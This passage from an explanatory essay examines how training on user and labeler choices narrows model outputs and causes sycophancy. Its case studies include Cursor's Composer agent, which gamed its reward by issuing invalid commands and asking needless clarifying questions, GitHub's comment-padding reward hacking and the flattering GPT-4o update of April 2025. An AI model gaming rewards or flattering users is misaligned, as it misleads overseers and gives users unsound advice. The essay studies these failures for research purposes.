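The correction left FeedME as a possible cause of mode collapse, but the evidence for this is limited. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-003 did not produce 97 unusually often. It suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint. However, the post compared the models on only a handful of prompts and found no consistent ranking. It also started with the wrong base model, davinci. Commenters pointed out that both newer models descended from code-davinci-002.

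One commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote far less varied poetry than its predecessor. He argued that the measure was flawed, because a model can have many possible next words at every step and still end every story with a wedding.

The comparison can't show which training method caused the narrowness. FeedME combined demonstrations with highly rated samples, and either could have caused it. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that the samples came from a mix of earlier trained models, with few if any from the base model. If some of those models had used RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied narrowness caused by RLHF. The two models may also have differed in their data, and text-davinci-003 may have had its own fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. A proper test would start from one base model and train it with each method separately, using the same candidates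 and judgements.

*SuperHF* (2023) came somewhat closer with Meta's LLaMA-7B. It made its own "FeedME" version of the model by fine-tuning on the preferred text from 49,516 pairs, then applied RLHF, which raised the reward only marginally. Perhaps the fine-tuning had already produced most of the improvement that training with the reward model could, but a weak attempt at RLHF would have given the same result.

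### How much variety a model loses

Fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model's replies less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by how likely two replies to the same prompt are to match, or how similar they are on average. They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching replies 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough training data, the ratio approached 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

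A model fine-tuned on winners should therefore end up about as varied as the winners are. If a model has very many equally likely replies, the winners of a perfect best-of-n choice match one another n²/(2n − 1) times as often as the original replies do. For n = 4, that is about 2.3 times as often, but with labelers as noisy as those in the GPT-2 experiment it would be about 1.2 times. So a single round narrows a model noticeably only if people choose carefully.

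Sampling further reduces variety because a rare answer may never appear among the candidates, even if a perfect chooser would treat it the same as an equally good common one. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has an 83% chance of being absent from 192 attempts. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between common and rare answers. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes the loss of variety among correct answers to two biases. The first affects which answers get selected, and the second gives those same answers disproportionately large updates.

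*MusaCoder* (2026) reports a loss of variety in a practical system, a model trained to write code for graphics processors. The developers sampled several programs per task, discarded those that failed automatic tests and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They report that this "severely constricted the output distribution", which left less variety for the reinforcement learning that followed. They changed the filter to also keep different ways of writing a correct program.

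#### Following one family of models through training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) has the most detailed recent measurements, taken on Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers publish every stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. Two branches of the family, Think and Instruct, went through the same kinds of training on different data. The table gives the average change in variety at each stage, in points, with the original model set at 100.

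| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on model-written answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

Think's fine-tuning answers came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range, which probably explains why Think narrowed so much earlier. But Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the answers came from. Neither branch was fine-tuned on its own chosen outputs, so these losses don't directly measure the effect of a selection loop.

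Other versions skipped both fine-tuning and DPO, and were trained by reinforcement learning on the original model's own attempts. They kept 93% of the variety on average but improved much less, scoring between 50% and 61% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of what the model had lost was valid alternatives. On mathematics, between 57% and 64% remained. On one programming test 38% remained, and on another less than 10%, so on both, training had mainly removed wrong programs. Stories can't be checked for correctness, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, while their variety fell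 by 63%.

Choosing training examples for variety as well as quality may limit how alike the model's outputs become. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for preference pairs by changing which replies are picked as winner and loser, so that training doesn't always favour the most typical good answer.

The variety of a model's outputs also determines how much the next round of choosing can achieve. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each school mathematics problem, the original model's accuracy rose by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had less room to improve, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical. A person picking the best of four answers from such a model would have little to choose between.

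## Products that learn from what their users accept

Even the people OpenAI paid to judge GPT-2's summaries took shortcuts. Users of a deployed product are usually busy with something else when they choose. A programmer accepts a suggested line of code in order to use it, and the company that makes the tool records the acceptance as a judgement. Companies collect huge numbers of these choices, but they show only what suited the user at that moment.

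Several companies have described how they train on these choices. Nearly all the performance figures come from the companies themselves.

### Cursor's code completion

Cursor is a code editor with a model called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next change. Tab can suggest a change each time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

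The loop has five steps:

1. Show: the current model decides whether to suggest a change, and which one.
2. Record: the editor logs whether the user accepts or rejects the suggestion.
3. Reward: Cursor converts the response into a number.
4. Retrain: Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning.
5. Release: users receive the new model, and their responses to it supply the next round of data.

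Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. It hurries because the calculation in step 4 is only correct for suggestions from the model being trained, and suggestions made before an update came from a slightly different model.

Each record covers a single candidate, so it contains less information than a preference comparison. An acceptance shows that the suggestion was good enough to use, but not whether the model could have written a better one.

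#### How the reward sets the threshold

Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes no model could know what the user is about to do. One solution is to add a filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival of Cursor, scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, so they built that decision into the reward.

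In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, then

expected reward for showing = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, the point at which the expected reward is zero. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance.

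The same method works for any threshold t. Rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection give an expected reward of p − t. One accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones at a threshold of 25%, but for only one at 50%. The right threshold depends on how annoying a useless suggestion is, which can't be determined from records of what users accepted. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and the chance to jump to other places in the code.

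#### Reading the 28% improvement

Jackson and colleagues report that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01.

If users previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the suggestions themselves improved. Deleting 21 of the 70 rejected suggestions would have raised the acceptance rate by 27% on its own. However, no filter could pick out only the suggestions that users were going to reject, so the new model probably wrote some better ones too.

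If Tab stops offering some kind of change too early, it also stops collecting data on whether users would accept it. Policy gradient methods depend on some randomness in the model's behaviour, so an unpopular kind of suggestion can still appear occasionally, but too rarely to provide much evidence.

### GitHub's trouble with acceptance rates

GitHub originally trained Copilot's code completion to get the highest possible acceptance rate. The company explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which did not match what developers said they needed.

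If 90% of users accept and keep a suggested closing bracket and 30% accept and keep a suggested 200-character function, the bracket has three times the acceptance rate. But users keep an average of 60 characters per suggestion for the function and only 0.9 for the bracket.

GitHub therefore began to count accepted-and-retained characters, meaning text that users accept and then leave in their code. It also tracks how often Copilot shows a completion, how quickly the first part appears and how well suggestions fit the flow of coding. A later model produced 20% more accepted-and-retained characters and had a 12% higher acceptance rate, with 35% less delay.

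Measures that count characters have the opposite weakness of rewarding length. An early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote completions that were too long and full of comments. GitHub describes this as reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the job better. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused this, but a count of retained characters would do little to discourage extra comments, since harmless ones can stay in a program for years. The company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

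#### Showing fewer suggestions

Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict changes anywhere in a file, show the same trade-off as Cursor's figures. GitHub compared each of three 2025 releases with the version then in use through A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users at the same time. The last column multiplies the first two changes, assuming both are relative.

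| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Total accepted, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but the only large rise in accepted suggestions. Some developers then complained that they were seeing too many suggestions, and later releases showed fewer. Others wanted the tool to make suggestions more often, so no single threshold would have suited everyone.

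GitHub first trained this model on pull requests, which are finished changes that a programmer submits for review. The attempt failed because pull requests contain almost no cases in which the right action was to leave the code alone, and they omit the abandoned and half-finished edits that come before the final version. The resulting model was reluctant to touch unfinished code and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Training on recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked better.

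For later reinforcement learning, GitHub graded the suggestions with a large reasoning model instead of clicks. Users' responses still helped decide which version to release, and nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May model before one succeeded in November. Clicks are a better test when they are kept out of the reward, because the model hasn't been directly trained to get them.

GitHub has since moved closer to a full selection loop. From 24 April 2026, it trains on data from individual Copilot plans unless users opt out, including the outputs they accept or modify and their thumbs ratings. Earlier training on Microsoft employees' data had raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. The new policy excludes business and enterprise accounts, so the model learns mainly from individual users, who may work differently from company teams. According to GitHub's *Updates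 to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company does not train on private code in storage, but it may use snippets that Copilot processes while someone works on that code.

### Cursor's coding agent

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent, which carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and that training on real use avoids having to simulate that person.

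In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates the model and runs coding tests to catch serious declines. If the model passes, Cursor releases it to users. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions to improve the model.

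An A/B test of Composer 1.5 found that:

- the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often;
- users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message 3.13% less often;
- delay fell by 10.3%.

The gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Some of the drop in complaints could be due to the shorter wait.

#### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of completing a task. Its expected reward for trying is −0.4, but an invalid command removes the example from the data and avoids the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

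The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it could not lose points for code it never wrote, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Composer could always avoid a penalty by asking another one, and the share of interactions with edits fell sharply. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

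Tab's reward also gives zero for inaction, but there the zero is deliberate. Unlike someone who gives an agent a task, the user of a completion tool hasn't asked for anything and loses little when it suggests nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with than simulations do, because people notice when their work isn't getting done. That may be true of crude tricks, but the engineers found the problem with clarifying questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, a measure separate from the reward.

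Cursor trains on synthetic tasks as well as feedback from its users. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as for Composer 2.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Programmers can run the code they accept, but ChatGPT's users often ask for advice or opinions, which they can't test in the same way. The best-documented failure of training on users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024. The update made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or good advice.

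According to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two replies, and those choices helped train GPT-4o. People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

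#### What OpenAI changed

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that memory sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy, although it had no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

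Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose that a frank reply to someone's business plan scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.84 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. If approval started with no weight, two changes that each shifted 20% of the total weight to it would look safe when tested separately, but together they would make the reward favour flattery.

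#### The tests and the decision to release

OpenAI's automated tests of the update mostly looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that the version known internally as HH stood out among several finalists. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily.

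However, the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward. In such tests, OpenAI usually measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on all of these, whether or not its advice is sound. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy.

People who tried the model by hand were less happy, and some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. It is uncertain how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. The employees said the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate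 users in extravagant language.

OpenAI chose to release the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

#### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday chief executive Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, as quoted in Fortune.

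The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The reward introduced with HH therefore can't account for all of the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

#### How much of the blame belongs to the thumbs

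Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May attributed the problem to a combination of changes and was tentative about the role of each. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI found a single cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users had liked.

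None of these accounts describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the size of user approval's contribution is unknown. It very probably played some part, since it is the change most directly linked to flattery, and controlled research has found that people often favour responses that agree with them.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

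Commercial pressure to use the signal remained. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users found it cold, and Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. That December he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Journal. OpenAI told the newspaper that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. In February 2026, as OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day.

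### Meta's chat characters

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a chatbot that learns from its users. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much those users did with them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second.

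Most of the reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these predictions largely agreed with the main reward model about which version was better. Nie and colleagues still judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

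- Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and then rate the final answer, so the thumbs predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so it also favoured flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative responses differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could score the activity instead of the reply.
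- The predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Meta's thumbs signal undervalued clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward for edits overvalued them. Neither measured whether a question was worth asking. Meta ended up using its two predictions only to help rank candidates for fine-tuning.

The main reward model could also be misleading. When trained on user conversations, it rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. A reward model trained on Meta's internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Real users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and its regularity barely changed. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta now aims for a new version's replies to be rated higher about 60% of the time, and treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

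A model's habits can also grow without being rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts. A model's old replies can therefore influence its next version even if nobody chose them.

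Fresh conversations were still valuable. Meta trained one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with older versions. Users engaged 10.6% more with the first model, which supports Cursor's case for collecting new data quickly.

### Comparing clicks, thumbs and text kept later

Each signal has a different delay and a different weakness:

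| Signal | When it arrives | What it tends to favour | How a model could raise it without being more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestion | Within seconds | Short, obvious suggestions | Show only what users are nearly certain to accept |
| Thumbs-up | After a reply, often at the end of a conversation | Agreement, thanks and final answers | Flatter the user |
| Continued conversation | Within minutes | Long chats over quick answers | End every reply with a question |
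| Text kept later | Minutes to weeks, depending on when the company checks | Safe edits, and long ones if the measure counts characters | Add harmless comments and avoid risky changes |
| Return visits | Days or weeks | Habit as well as usefulness | Encourage dependence |

Clicks come quickly and are easy to link to one output, but the user may have only glanced at the text. Clicks also depend on how outputs are presented, as position bias shows. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a more direct measure of opinion, but they come only from people who bother to rate a reply. Generated code that stays in a program is stronger evidence, because it usually has to work with the rest of the program. Even so, code with a hidden bug counts as a success until somebody finds the bug, and a programmer may delete good code because the plan changed.

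Waiting longer to judge an edit gives users more time to find mistakes, but it conflicts with rapid retraining. If Cursor checked whether an edit had lasted a week while releasing a model every five hours, it would be evaluating a model about 33 versions old. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. They expect longer tasks to give less frequent but clearer feedback, since users will judge a complete result.

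But a long delay doesn't guarantee a good signal. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent than about whether users accomplish what they came for, and it treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. Yet its own research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe this finding as a correlation, and unhappy people may simply use chatbots more. Still, counting return visits as success would mean counting heavy users' dependence on the chatbot as success too.

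## What choosers reward by mistake and what they cannot see

A choice records which text looked best to one person at one moment. With more time, or after acting on the advice, the same person might have chosen differently. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three measures of an output that are easy to confuse:

- whether it is correct, as careful judges with no time limit would decide;
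- whether a person in a hurry says it is correct;
- how highly a reward model, or some other cheap substitute for a person, scores it.

RLHF raises the substitute's score. The model's answers improve only where that score still follows correctness.

### Random mistakes and shared bias

Suppose choosers compare pairs of equally good replies, only one of which agrees with the user. If they only made random mistakes, the agreeing reply would win about half the time. Chance would typically shift that share by 5 percentage points in 100 comparisons and by half a point in 10,000.

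Suppose choosers lean slightly towards agreement, so that the agreeing reply wins 52% of the time. Nobody could tell this from luck in 100 comparisons. In 10,000, the two-point lean is four times the typical chance error, and a reward model can learn it. Even if three choices in ten were random, the rate would only fall to 51.4%, and more data would still reveal the lean.

The damage depends on how developers use the choices. Suppose a model agrees with the user in half of its replies, and choosers prefer an agreeing reply to a non-agreeing one 52% of the time. If developers fine-tuned the model on the winners of random pairs, agreeing replies would make up 51% of the training set. RLHF can have a much larger effect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.08. Fully optimized RLHF would multiply the odds of agreement by exp(0.08/β), where β is the strength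 of the KL penalty. With β at 0.05, the model would agree 83% of the time.

The labelers in the GPT-2 project shared a bias of this kind towards copied summaries. Researchers have most closely studied the bias towards answers that agree with the chooser, because it leads to sycophancy.

### When preference training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preferences makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. They divide the replies to such a prompt into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. If the original model endorses it with probability p, then after ideal RLHF

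new share of agreeing replies = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(score/β) over the agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over the other replies. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

With a strong KL penalty, so that training changes the model only slightly, the condition simplifies: agreement rises if agreeing replies have the higher average score. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 3. Agreeing replies average only 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, the results are:

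| β | m₁ | m₀ | Share of agreeing replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 45% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 85% |

The same reward model therefore reduces sycophancy under gentle training and increases it under aggressive training, so a developer who tested only gentle training would miss the increase.

#### Where the score gap comes from

Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction can create a gap between the two groups' average scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this gap equals the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing reply over the correction.

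The kind of reply that usually wins may not be the kind the reward model favours on average. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 55% of the time in each of nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd. The log-odds for the nine mild preferences add up to 1.8, and the strong one contributes −2.9, so the reward model would favour correction on average.

Choosers may also prefer replies that agree with the person asking, whether that person is a climate sceptic or an activist. Even a dataset balanced between the two sides could then train a reward model to score agreement highly.

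Choosers may reward replies that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If the cause is a shared mistake, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

#### Measuring the gap and removing it

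To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added pressure from the user to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

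They then had an ordinary fine-tuned model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Picking from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest. This confirms the direction of the effect, although it is close to what one would expect from the scores alone. The researchers had instructed the model to write the 128 agreeing and correcting replies, so these may differ from what it would write without those instructions.

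Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief:

penalty = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀

In the example with β at 0.5, the penalty would be 0.86, and agreement would stay at 50% instead of rising to 85%. Of all the ways to prevent a rise, this penalty changes the result of RLHF the least, as measured by KL divergence. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several replies.

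The penalty requires software that can detect when a belief is false and when a reply endorses it. Endorsement can be subtle, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also only stops agreement from rising, so a model that was already sycophantic would remain so.

### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that models usually are sycophantic before preference training begins. They tested three families of small models whose makers publish a copy from each stage of training, and used three measures:

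- **Pushback:** how often the model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects.
- **Opinion:** how often it sides with the views of a user who has just described them. A neutral model would score 50%.
- **Social:** how often it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise when giving advice.

The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies at each stage.

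| Measure | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
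| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Fine-tuning raised social sycophancy much more, by 27 to 35 points. The biggest late increase, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion score, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

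AI models did the grading, a weakness this study shares with most of the field. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the common measures and found that none tested whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of this agreement in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each training text produced it. The average was similar for fine-tuning data and preference data, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning data.

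These averages probably understate the effect of preference data. Preference training uses the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, and in all three families the chosen replies scored higher on the sycophancy pattern. A small but consistent difference can matter more than a large volume of text.

### How far both accounts can be right

Shapira and colleagues ask which way preference training pushes a model on a given prompt, while Yang and colleagues ask how much of the final model's average sycophancy was present before that training. If reward models favour agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, preference training could make the model more sycophantic on many prompts while its average sycophancy barely changed or even fell.

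The accounts are also compatible for another reason. RLHF makes some existing replies more common, so it can only amplify agreement that the model already shows, and that agreement comes from fine-tuning. A model that already has an opinion score of 92% after fine-tuning has little room to get worse.

They do conflict over what developers should fix. If most sycophancy comes from fine-tuning data, penalizing it during RLHF would leave most of it in place. But a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data that Yang and colleagues examined was written by other models that had already had preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears at fine-tuning may therefore have started with people's choices about an earlier model. In a selection loop that fine-tunes on chosen outputs, people's choices and the fine-tuning data are not separate sources of sycophancy, because the choices determine the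 data.

These small open models also don't show what happens when a company gives users' approval much more weight, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Which kinds of agreement people reward

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore examined whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They had an AI grader rate the replies in three collections of human choices on a seven-point scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation.

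Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains the choices of crowdworkers who judged replies as if the requests were their own. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, collects visitors' votes on replies to their own prompts. Community Alignment samples annotators in five countries to capture differences in values. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

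| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply wins about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is reasonable, since it is often largest where the user was right. This weakens the claim that people teach models to flatter them. But a reward model trained on such data could still learn that agreement is good in general, and so favor replies that agree with users who are wrong.

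The results for invalid moral claims are more worrying. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured replies that validated such claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred replies that didn't. This fits the conjecture that people are most biased when they judge replies to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. The agreeable replies may also have been better in other respects, such as clarity. In practice, who the choosers are and what they are asked to do can reverse the bias.

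#### Agreement from an AI judge's instructions

Replacing people with an AI judge may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and asked Claude to write a grading guide for each. In the guide for supportiveness, Claude instructed the judge to reward replies that "validate their views", although the request had not mentioned agreement.

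They then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with a judge that emphasised the value and some with a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group failed to challenge doubtful claims 39.9% of the time and the second group 36.9%. The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. All 20 values produced a gap in the same direction, but the direction varied with 20 randomly chosen values. The result therefore shows that a badly worded guide can have this effect, but not how often guides do.

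Some sycophancy appears without retraining. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, the rate at which 14 models failed to challenge doubtful claims rose by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A company that collects choices from personalised conversations may therefore already be offering people more agreeable answers to choose from.

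### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

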